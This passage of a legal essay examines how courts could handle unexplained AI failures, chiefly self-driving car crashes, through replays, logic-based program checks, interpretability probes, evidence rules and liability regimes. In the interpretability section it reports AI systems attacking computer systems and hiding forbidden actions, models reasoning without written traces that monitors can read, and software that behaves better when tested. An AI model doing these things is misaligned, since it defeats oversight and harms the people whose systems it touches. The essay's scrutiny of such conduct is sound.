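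Some developers fill the gap with driving world models, learned systems that generate video of what would follow a different action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two of them on 186 simulated cases. In some cases, a car emerged from a side street just after the replay began to differ from the original recording. The models had only the video up to that point, so they often generated a smooth, plausible video without the car. On a scale where 0 means the event vanished and 1 means the video reproduced it, the models scored 0.38 and 0.31 overall. When the researchers also gave them the rest of the original recording, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

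Those tests covered only one second of driving, with other vehicles on fixed paths, so longer replays may be worse. Jurors could easily find such a film convincing. A lawyer should ask whether it shows everything in the real recording.

A replay can also substitute a different driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replaces the tested system with a standard braking rule and keeps the other car's path the same. If the rule prevents the collision, better braking would have been enough. If it doesn't, steering might still have prevented it. This is a good response to GM's argument about the X-car that any car might have skidded.

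For a design defect claim, the most useful comparison is with a version the company already had. If an earlier version brakes for the truck, the company had a safer design and made it worse. A later version is weaker evidence, because the company may not have been able to build it when it sold the car. Rival models are harder to use, because they are built for images from different cameras in different positions and may not work on this car's recording. The expert may have to test the rival cars on a track, as Tesla's expert did in Benavides.

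### How likely is it that a safer version would have braked?

Suppose the car saved only part of its recording, and nobody knows how much glare or mud there was. The expert runs 1,000 replays with different amounts of each. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The model fails to brake 620 times, and a safer version that was available when the company sold the car fails 30 times. The excess share is

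(620 − 30) / 620 ≈ 95%.

The safer version would have avoided 95% of the model's failures. The model failed in the real crash, so on these figures there is a 95% chance that the safer version would have braked.

Now suppose the expert has only fleet data, which show that cars with this model crash 1.3 times as often as similar cars. Out of every 130 crashes, 100 would be expected anyway, and the excess share is

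0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 23%.

That falls well short of the "more likely than not" standard. The excess share would exceed 50% only if the crash rate were more than twice the normal rate.

Chance has little effect on the replay figure. With 1,000 runs, the 62% failure rate is accurate to within about three percentage points, and the excess share stays between roughly 93% and 97%. The figure depends much more on three assumptions. First, the model must react to simulated glare as it would to real glare. Second, the expert must have tried each amount of glare about as often as it was likely to occur that evening, because an expert who chose mostly blinding glare could make almost any camera system look bad. Third, the model's failure to brake must always lead to a crash, although an alert driver might have braked instead.

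The formula also assumes that the safer version never fails where the original succeeds. If that is true, the safer version's 30 failures are all among the original's 620, and it would have avoided the other 590, or 95%. If its 30 failures instead all happen in runs where the original braked, it would have avoided all 620, or 100%. So 95% is the minimum, and the expert can find the exact figure by comparing the two versions run by run.

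No one can make that comparison with fleet data. The 100 expected crashes might not be the same crashes that happen to cars with this model, so the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues note that, in general, data that don't settle what would have happened can give only bounds. A plaintiff with no other evidence should still lose, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. But a maker would be wrong to tell the jury that the fleet data show its model was probably not the cause.

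An average over the whole fleet can also hide a strong case. Suppose 35 of the 130 crashes involved stopped trucks at dusk, when 5 would be normal. The excess share for those crashes is 30 / 35, about 86%. Plaintiffs should therefore ask for data on similar crashes and define "similar" before they look, since anyone who divides the data finely enough will find a group with a high excess share by chance.

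### Questioning a program with logic

A replay tests one set of conditions at a time and can miss the one that matters. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that can check every value in a range at once. The tool converts the program into a logical formula, which an investigator then uses to ask what the program would have done in other circumstances.

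An invented example shows how it works. Imagine a very simple model in which the truck's score depends only on its brightness, b, on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.2 + 0.01b.

The car brakes if the score is above 0.7. On the evening of the crash b was 10, so the score was 0.3. The tool replaces the 10 with an unknown and follows every route through the program, noting what would have to be true for the program to take it. Here there are two routes. The car brakes if b is above 50 and otherwise keeps going. A program that proves theorems automatically can then answer three kinds of question:

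- **Did** the car fail to brake at a brightness of 10? Yes.
- **Might** it have braked at some brightness between 40 and 60? Yes, for example at 55.
- **Would** it have braked at every brightness between 40 and 60? No, for example not at 45.

An investigator can answer a "might" question with one example, but needs a proof that covers every case to answer a "would" question. If the proof fails, the tool provides a counterexample, which may suggest the next question.

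Judson and colleagues tried this on three simulated cars that ran the same code with differently trained models. In training, the standard car lost many points for crashing and gained some for speed. The impatient car gained points only for speed, and the pathological car gained most of its points from crashes. All three entered an intersection without the right of way and hit a car that had signalled a right turn but gone straight. The crash looked the same each time, but the researchers could tell the cars apart by asking two questions.

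| Car | Could a different turn signal have kept it still? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The pathological car would have waited until it could crash. Most answers took less than 20 seconds, but they took two to five minutes when the investigators let the other car's position take any value within a range.

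The tool checks the whole program, including the ordinary code around the learned part. In another example, a health-risk program was written for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches. It calculated a body mass index about 700 times too small and therefore classified a high-risk person as low-risk. The learned part was correct, so an expert who tested only that part would have found nothing wrong.

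The company supplies both the program and the logs, and the method assumes that both are genuine. Judson and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that "while the human can lie, the car cannot". They mention "defeat devices" themselves, which are programs that detect a test and behave better during it. The tool also requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and it shows what the car would have decided but not what would then have happened on the road. Most importantly, Judson and colleagues left deep neural networks, the kind of model that reads camera images, to future work, so the tool could check the 0.7 threshold in the truck example but not the millions of weights that produced the 0.3.

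Some of the same researchers added the road in a companion paper. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, calculate how close a car's choices came to the choices most likely to cause a collision:

(p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min).

Here p is the probability of a collision given how the car drives, and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any realistic way of driving would give. If p_min is 5%, p_max is 85% and p is 21%, the score is 0.16 / 0.80, or 0.2, which is little evidence that the car was aiming for a collision. If p_min and p_max are close together, the car had little control, so the score means little. When the result is unclear, the method adds similar scenarios, such as one in which the pedestrian is visible earlier. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, continues this work.

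The method needs a mathematical model of the road and everyone on it, which opposing experts would dispute. It also treats a high score as evidence of "intentional behavior", a term that could mislead a jury. A car that can't detect pedestrians might score high because it never slows down for them. A plaintiff claiming a design defect need only show that a reasonable design would have braked.

### Can anyone look inside?

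Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside learned models, offers a partial way to tell whether a network that does all the driving missed a parked car or detected it and kept going. The expert records the network's internal numbers for thousands of images and trains a second, much simpler model, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether a vehicle is ahead. If the probe works well and finds a vehicle at the moment of the crash, the network had that information.

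Finding information in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network used it to decide whether to brake. The expert can test this by changing the internal numbers that the probe relies on and seeing whether the braking changes. This experiment provides much better evidence than the probe alone, but it requires the network's weights.

No one can yet fully explain a large model, and researchers have become less focused on trying. Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards more practical problems. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). That team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret, but it now concentrates on work that could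 improve safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey writes that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so there is a growing need to investigate the causes. The team has put significant effort into such investigations, which are close to what a court would want. However, the company is investigating its own models, and a court would want an outside expert to be able to repeat the work.

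An expert can read the reasoning that some models write out, but may miss the step that mattered by reading only that text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a newer tool that translates a language model's internal activity into words. One part turns a set of internal numbers into a text description, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Anthropic trains the two together and scores them on how close the rebuilt numbers are to the originals. A good score shows the text carries a lot of information about the numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true. Lindsey writes that it has become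 more urgent to improve and evaluate tools that inspect internal activity directly, because models may be doing more of their thinking without writing it down.

An expert who offered one of these text descriptions as proof of causation would probably have trouble meeting the Daubert standard. It would be safer to use the tool to form a theory and then test the theory with a replay. If the description mentions glare, the expert can remove the glare in the replay and see whether the car brakes. After Selna's ruling on the untested bug, an expert with a working copy of the model would have little excuse for not running the replay.

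### Protecting the company's secrets

A company has good reason to guard its weights, because a rival who steals them can use them almost immediately, while one who steals source code still has to understand it and build it into a product. Training data may also include images of people who never agreed to their use in a lawsuit.

Replay tests need not expose much of this. The company can keep the model on its own computers while a neutral administrator checks the hash, runs the expert's inputs and returns the outputs. Judson and colleagues similarly designed their tool so that an investigator needs to know only what the inputs and outputs mean. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that companies set up secure access programmes for investigators who need to see more.

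This arrangement would be enough for most replays, but not for probes or retraining, which require the weights or the data. Judges will have to decide when a plaintiff's need justifies that access. CLM's lawyer expects plaintiffs to demand training data, model architecture, test procedures and internal messages, and tells companies to prepare for "the discovery fight of a lifetime". EU law also lets courts order disclosure. Courts could reasonably start with replays and allow deeper access if the replays show a failure that the outputs can't explain.

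### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already applies to an expert who presents a replay in an American federal court. The rule is less clear about a machine's output that nobody presents as an expert opinion. For example, if a carmaker offered a printout from its own software giving a 92% probability of driver error, and only a records clerk testified about where the printout came from, the plaintiff could not cross-examine the software.

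Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this loophole, as LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) explains. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, if one side offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, the judge would have to apply Rule 702's reliability tests for a human witness. The rule would exempt basic scientific instruments.

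The federal committee on evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer. After the comment period and a meeting in May 2026, the committee decided not to move the rule forward. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference for the fall of 2026 to gather more views. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

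The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation objects to the term "machine-generated evidence", which taken literally would include any computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, has suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording is better because the danger comes from the machine's conclusions. Some critics also fear that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert, but Roth replies that the current rules already allow this.

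Rule 707 would probably change little for someone suing because a car failed to detect a truck, since that plaintiff needs an expert anyway to explain the replay and connect it to the crash. It would matter more to a plaintiff when the carmaker offers a printout as evidence, because under the current rules the plaintiff has to persuade the judge to exclude it.

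## Which liability rules could decide a case when the failure cannot be explained?

A replay may prove that a learned model missed something without showing why. The court then has to decide the case on some other question. Legal scholars have proposed several, most of which would let a judge rule without an explanation of the model, but they disagree about who should win.

In a hypothetical crash, a privately owned car is driving itself through a town at 30 mph on a dry evening while its owner reads in the back. A woman crosses the road ahead, in plain view for three seconds, and the car hits her without braking. The maker has kept the exact model and the recording. In every replay, the model gives her a score of about 0.2, and the car brakes only when the score is above 0.7. When experts change the light, her clothes and her position, the score rises and falls, but they can't find a pattern.

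| What the court would ask | Likely result for the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Were the developers careless? | Depends on the company's records |
| Was there a safer design? | Wins if she can produce one |
| Would an attentive human driver have stopped? | Wins |
| Could the rest of the car have limited the harm? | Wins part of her claim, perhaps all |
| Is the fleet as a whole safe enough? | Probably loses |
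| Did the car injure her? | Wins, perhaps a smaller sum |

### Careless developers

Courts already ask the first question in negligence cases. In an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, favours negligence law because it directs attention to the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. The pedestrian's lawyer would look at how many people at dusk appeared in the test pictures, whether engineers had investigated earlier misses, and who approved the release. None of this requires explaining the 0.2.

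Causation is the weak point. Suppose the company skipped a test with 1,000 pictures of pedestrians at dusk, which any careful developer would have run, and the model misses one such pedestrian in 5,000. The chance that the test would have caught even one miss is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

So the company was careless, but the missing test would probably have found nothing. A larger test, with 5,000 pictures, would have a 63% chance of finding the problem, but the pedestrian would then have to persuade the court that a careful company would have run it. Choi (2019) observes in *Software As a Profession* that courts and commentators have avoided defining reasonable care for people who write software. Newer car safety standards fill some of that gap.

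A company that took reasonable care pays nothing under a negligence rule, however badly its car hurt someone. Supporters of the rule accept this because makers of useful products then don't have to pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The injured people or their health insurers pay instead.

### A safer model

Under a design-defect test that requires a safer alternative, the pedestrian has several candidates:

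- an earlier version of the model that gives her a score of 0.9
- a copy retrained on more pictures of people at dusk
- a radar that brakes for anything solid ahead, whatever the model's score
- a lower speed limit for the car after dark

Courts should be most suspicious of the retrained copy, because an expert can keep training it until it passes on this one recording. If the original model injures 40 people per billion miles, a copy that brakes for this woman but misses more cyclists might injure 44, making it less safe overall. A court should insist on tests across the whole range of driving, using images not used in the retraining. The expert will need the maker's data to run those tests.

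The radar and the speed limit avoid most of this trouble because an expert can test them without retraining anything. The arguments for them resemble the geofencing argument in Benavides.

Peck, in the Hastings Law Journal, predicts a "short shelf life" for the requirement that plaintiffs show an alternative design, partly because of over-the-air updates and hidden capabilities. But updates also help plaintiffs meet the requirement, since each release gives them another design to compare with the one that failed.

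In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a fix made after the injury to prove a defect, though the court may admit it to show that the fix was feasible if the maker disputes this. Developers therefore have much less reason to fear that an improvement will be used to prove the earlier version defective. The rule doesn't protect a maker that had a better version before the crash and left the old one in the car.

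### The computer as a driver

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, who testified in Bookout, propose in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* that the law treat the system as a driver. This "computer driver", a legal fiction, would be negligent whenever it showed less care than we would expect from an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances, and the maker would pay.

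This makes the pedestrian's case easy. At 30 mph the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. An attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel 20 metres before braking and another 11 while braking hard, stopping with about nine metres to spare. A jury could decide this from the video. Koopman explains in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that product liability would keep its usual role but would no longer be the only remedy for everyday crashes.

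The fiction also has a constitutional purpose. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers. If a computer that drives is only equipment, authority over liability could shift to the federal government, and *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) argues for a statute to prevent that. For cars that share the driving with a person, Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* sets out four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and rules for the handover between them. Without such rules, a maker could have the car return control to the person a second before impact and then blame that person for the crash.

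Automated cars make different mistakes from people, and comparing them with an attentive human driver one crash at a time counts those mistakes but not the crashes the cars avoid. Suppose automated cars injure 40 pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 100, and an attentive person would have stopped in 25 of the 40 cases. The maker pays for those 25 injuries and gets no credit for the 60 injuries avoided. Human drivers get no such credit either. A driver who hits a pedestrian after thirty years of careful driving still pays in full. As a rule about compensation, this seems fair to makers as well as victims, and 25 claims is far fewer than human drivers would have generated.

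Jurors may not apply the standard evenly. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) lists reasons they could be harsh on makers, including dread of unfamiliar risks, hindsight, and anger at companies that overstated their cars' safety. In other cases the standard may be too lenient. If the woman had crossed an unlit road where a radar could have detected her but no human could have seen her, the computer driver would not have been negligent, and she would again have to argue about the car's design.

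### Containing the error

In 1968 a federal appeals court held in *Larsen v. General Motors* that a carmaker must take reasonable care to make its cars safer in collisions, even collisions it did nothing to cause. Under this crashworthiness doctrine, the maker is liable for crash injuries that a better design would have prevented. *Crashworthy Code* (Choi 2019) extends the idea to software, arguing that because some software failures are statistically inevitable, courts should require code to fail more safely rather than to be perfect. According to a review in Jotwell, a court would inspect the code to see whether it used reasonable methods of fault tolerance, which limit what an error can do while it lasts.

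The 2005 Camry would have done badly on this test. The case would have centred on the misplaced fail-safes and the weak watchdog, and the plaintiffs would not have had to identify the bug that stopped Task X. They would still have had to prove that some software error occurred, because better fault tolerance would not have prevented a crash caused by a driver pressing the wrong pedal.

Failures of a learned model are harder to detect. A separate chip can detect that a task has stopped, but not that a model still running normally has wrongly given a pedestrian a score of 0.2. A second model trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistake. Protection has to come from something that works differently, such as the radar, or from a rule about what the car does after an impact. Such a rule could have prevented some of the pedestrian's injuries in the Cruise case.

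Suppose a radar would have reacted late and slowed the car from 30 to 15 mph before it hit the woman, cutting the energy of the impact by three quarters. Under the crashworthiness doctrine, the maker generally owes her only for the injuries she would have avoided in the slower impact, and courts disagree about which side must prove how large that share is. If the radar would have stopped the car, Choi's test and the safer-design test give nearly the same answer. His test holds makers only to known techniques, so it should do little to discourage new products.

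### The record of the whole fleet

Geistfeld (2017), in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles*, would judge the system's overall safety rather than the single crash. One program drives every car in the fleet, so the fleet resembles a single, very experienced driver. If regulators set a performance threshold and the cars met it, a crash by a properly functioning car would not by itself make the design defective. Makers would remain liable for inadequate warnings, for breaking the federal rules and for designs that fail to treat bystanders and customers equally. Geistfeld aims to give makers predictable liability without hindering a technology that could save lives.

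Total deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose that human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and that the automated fleet kills 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance. Total deaths fall by half, which might satisfy a regulator, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Koopman and Widen therefore treat a lower total risk as only one of several conditions for calling an automated car safe. They also want makers to avoid negligent driving and shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Geistfeld's duty of equal treatment answers part of this objection, and a separate threshold for pedestrians would answer more of it.

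Verifying that a fleet meets the threshold also takes a great deal of driving. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for the school buses, a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower, and 500 million to show that it was less than half. A new company can't drive that far before it sells anything. Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles, but after each large update the old miles may no longer count.

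This is the only one of the six rules that rewards a maker for the crashes its cars avoid. The reward comes partly at the expense of the woman in the road, who may receive no compensation because the cars make other people safer.

### Paying without asking why

Strict liability in its fullest form would compensate her without any inquiry into defects. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, argued for a rule of this kind for accidents that nobody can explain. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, a 2026 article, would make the companies that build and deploy AI systems pay for all physical injuries arising from their use. He sets three conditions:

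- The company can reduce the danger more cheaply than anyone else.
- Consumers won't reduce it themselves, partly because their health insurers don't charge more to people who use risky AI products.
- The remaining accidents are separate events that an insurer can cover, unlike a market crash that hits every customer at once.

Self-driving cars plausibly meet all three, although an error in one update could injure many people in the same week. Logue's model is workers' compensation, with fixed benefits, administrators instead of juries, and no right to sue under state law for covered injuries. The pedestrian would be paid quickly but might receive much less than a jury would award. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, supported strict liability in *Driven to Safety* (2017), but it may be less supportive of this version.

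The best argument against the scheme is that people could pay twice to insure some of the same injury costs. Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance. Suppose injuries from these cars cost $100 per car per year, and health insurance already covers $70 of that. If makers become liable for the full $100, they will add it to the price of the car, and the public will still pay its health premiums. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave people worse off unless the gain in safety exceeds the extra cost of insurance.

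Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. Existing policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, and cyber insurance grew from similar beginnings into a $16.6 billion American business. This is a good answer to doubts that insurers will offer cover, but it doesn't address Geistfeld's point about paying twice. A better reply to him is that health insurers can often reclaim what they paid from the company at fault, which removes some of the duplication.

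Strict liability could also slow the adoption of a safer product. Suppose an ordinary car causes $1,000 of injuries a year, but drivers are liable for only $500 because nobody can prove fault for the rest. An automated car causes only $600, but its maker must pay all of it, so the safer car creates $100 more in liability. Its buyers should save on their own insurance, but Logue himself says health insurers don't adjust premiums for the safety of a customer's car. Holding human drivers strictly liable too would remove the distortion, but that is a much bigger reform. Logue expects his scheme to encourage more safety innovation than negligence does, because a maker would save money on every injury it prevented, including those for which no court would have blamed it.

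### Europe's presumptions

The European Union has chosen a middle course in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 product liability law and expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. This provision seems to fit an automatic brake better than a whole car. A better version of a product, including a later update, does not by itself prove a defect.

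The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this much easier. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a file of several million weights. The video of the crash would probably be enough to make the pedestrian's claim plausible.

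Article 10 then tells the court to presume a defect in any of three situations:

- **The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.** This covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that never recorded the crash has nothing to withhold, so the directive largely leaves open the gap that Selna's ruling left in the Toyota litigation.
- **The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.** A legal requirement to detect pedestrians would count. A voluntary standard such as MISRA C would not.
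- **An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.** The woman was in plain view on a dry road, which helps her. The maker will answer, as under the American malfunction doctrine, that even a good system sometimes misses someone.

Once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If a car is bad at detecting people at dusk and hits someone at dusk, the injury easily meets this condition.

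The directive also covers cases that remain unclear after disclosure. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely. An unexplained score of 0.2 is a clear example of such difficulty.

The second condition will matter more in some countries than in others, because the articles do not define "likely". German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so a rule that accepts likelihood gives claimants real help. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so the presumption adds little there unless "likely" means a lower standard than that.

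Failure records from other units of the same product could help a claimant prove a defect when the failure cannot be explained. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling in which the EU's highest court allowed courts to treat a pacemaker as defective because its product group failed far more often than normal, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. This reasoning carries over well to AI because every copy of a model has the same weights.

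The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that she stepped out too late for any car to stop. It can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless the country has removed that defence. Being unable to explain the miss would not be enough, because a large test at dusk could have revealed the defect without explaining it.

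The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Cars that reach the market before then stay under the 1985 law, which has no such presumptions. The new rules originally covered only products that reached the market "after 9 December", wording that the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* repeats, so neither law covered products launched on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the new rules to include that day.

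Member states must also write the directive into their own law by 9 December. A claimant generally can't rely on an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, she would depend on judges interpreting existing national law in line with the directive, or on a claim against the state for its delay.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that use AI systems made by others. In some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country still sets its own rules for these claims. In Italy, a draft decree would give people harmed by AI access to technical documents and a direct claim against the insurer, Negri reports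 in Il Sole 24 Ore.

### Who has to prove where the driver's foot was?

Under a 2017 amendment, South Korean law presumes a defect if the claimant first shows that the harm occurred during normal use, that its cause lay within the maker's practical control and that such harm does not ordinarily occur without a defect. South Korean court decisions have shown how much depends on these requirements.

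In December 2022 a grandmother was driving her 12-year-old grandson, Lee Dohyun, through Gangneung when their Tivoli Air hit a small car, then sped on for about 30 seconds through four intersections and fell into an underpass. Dohyun died, and his family sued the maker, KG Mobility, for 920 million won. The crash recorder showed the accelerator fully pressed for the last five seconds, but the family blamed the engine computer's software. In April 2024 the parties took part in a re-enactment on the same road. The family's lawyer said a court-appointed expert's analysis of the test supported the grandmother, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mismatch with Manufacturer's Shift Pattern*. KG Mobility disputed the results, according to Daum News' *KG Mobility refutes results of re-enactment test*.

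In May 2025 the court found for KG Mobility. The Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law So That Manufacturers Determine the Cause* reports that the court considered the recorder reliable and thought the grandmother had mistaken the accelerator for the brake. The speeds in the re-enactment had differed from the recorder's by only 8 to 14 km/h. Dohyun's father immediately said he would appeal.

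Two months later the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) made such claims harder to win. In 2018 a car travelled about 300 metres along a motorway shoulder at more than 200 km/h, with its hazard lights flashing, and went through a guardrail. The driver, a healthy 66-year-old with no record of speeding fines, died with her husband. Film from nearby cars showed that her brake lights were off for the last ten seconds or so. A lower court presumed a defect, but the Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that the family had to prove "normal use", which meant proving that she was not pressing the accelerator, and that her good record and the strangeness of the crash were not enough.

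The brake lights are fair evidence against the family. But the rule is harsh, because the presumption is supposed to help people who cannot prove what happened inside the car, and they must first prove how the driver used the pedals to receive it. St. John left sworn testimony about her foot, which a driver who dies in the crash cannot do. In this case, the car had also burned out.

Dohyun's family had campaigned for a law that would put the burden of proof on makers. The bill, known as the Dohyeon Act, lapsed with the 21st National Assembly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Current Product Liability Law Imposes Burden of Proof on Consumers*. When ministries discussed a change in 2023, the objections were the burden on carmakers, higher car prices and the lack of foreign precedents. The EU directive weakens the last objection, although it creates presumptions and does not fully reverse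 the burden of proof. A camera pointed at the pedals would be a cheaper remedy for future cases. The pedestrian hit by a self-driving car would not need to show which pedal was pressed, because nobody was driving. She could easily show normal use, and the dispute would move to whether such a crash ordinarily happens without a defect.

### Britain's insurers pay first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must compensate people injured in an accident that the vehicle caused while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker. In a case outside the Act, an injured person who sues a driver has to prove negligence (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, 2019).

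The pedestrian would therefore get her money without anyone examining the model. The dispute about the 0.2 would still happen, but between an insurer and a carmaker, which can both afford experts. An insurer that covers thousands of similar cars would also have claims data that no single victim could collect.

She must still prove that the vehicle "caused" the accident. The Act includes accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, but does not say whether a car causes an accident when it drives faultlessly and someone runs in front of it. Her compensation falls if she was careless. If insurers can't recover their payouts from makers because they can't prove a defect, vehicle owners will bear the cost through their premiums, and makers will have less reason to improve the model.

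The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising such vehicles. Its safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". This is close to Widen and Koopman's test, but it applies before the car goes on the road. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

English law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, according to the draft statement described in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. Someone else must therefore pay any damages, and for these vehicles Parliament has specified who pays first.

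### California's AB 316 and the American Law Institute

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

So the maker could not tell a California jury that the model decided on its own to keep driving. It could still argue that the design was reasonable and that a defect did not cause the crash. AB 316 creates no presumption in the pedestrian's favour, so she would need one of the existing theories of liability to win. The law may matter more to a company that uses someone else's model and wants to blame that model.

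The American Law Institute is trying to work out what those theories should require. Its project on civil liability for AI, announced in 2024, covers only bodily injury and property damage. Geistfeld, one of the project's two reporters, told the law firm Ballard Spahr that the institute chose to write principles because there are too few AI cases to restate. He also compared AI cases to lawsuits over drugs and toxic substances, in which courts already deal with causes that can be shown only as probabilities (Ballard Spahr, *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, 2026).

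The project is still at an early stage. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists no draft from it among those that members voted on in May 2026, and the institute scheduled a meeting of advisers on a preliminary draft for 30 October.

The reporters have defended different rules in their own articles. Geistfeld wants to revive the consumer-expectation test. Ketan Ramakrishnan, the other reporter, gives a "qualified defense" of negligence for the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, according to The ALI Adviser. In the pedestrian's case, the maker's warnings and promises would be important evidence under the consumer-expectation test. Her lawyers would look for evidence in the engineers' test records if the rule were negligence.

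## Do the car cases carry over to chatbots and AI agents?

Courts that dealt with unexplained car failures had several advantages. A car is a physical product that somebody buys. Engineers have written standards for it, a regulator can order a recall, and one company answers for the whole vehicle. Anyone can tell something is wrong when a car speeds up while its driver is braking. Courts lack most of these advantages with chatbots and with AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, although an agent breaking into a computer system is as obvious a failure as a runaway car.

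### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, so suits over chatbots begin with the question of whether a chatbot is a product, which was never in doubt for a Camry. The best-known answer comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in Florida. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people and celebrities. He became attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones* and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

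The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead in her *Order* (2025). At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order does not decide what caused the death.

Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. For example, they rejected claims that blamed a video game for a stabbing. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver said that the app had distracted the driver. Conway followed that approach and held that Character.AI was a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check ages or let users block indecent content, and that its characters imitated human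 habits such as stuttering.

This distinction works well for a missing age check but poorly for the chatbot's words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But a chatbot's design and training produce every sentence it writes, so if later courts read her reasoning broadly, any bad answer could be a design defect. A narrow reading would leave plaintiffs arguing about features such as age checks and stutters.

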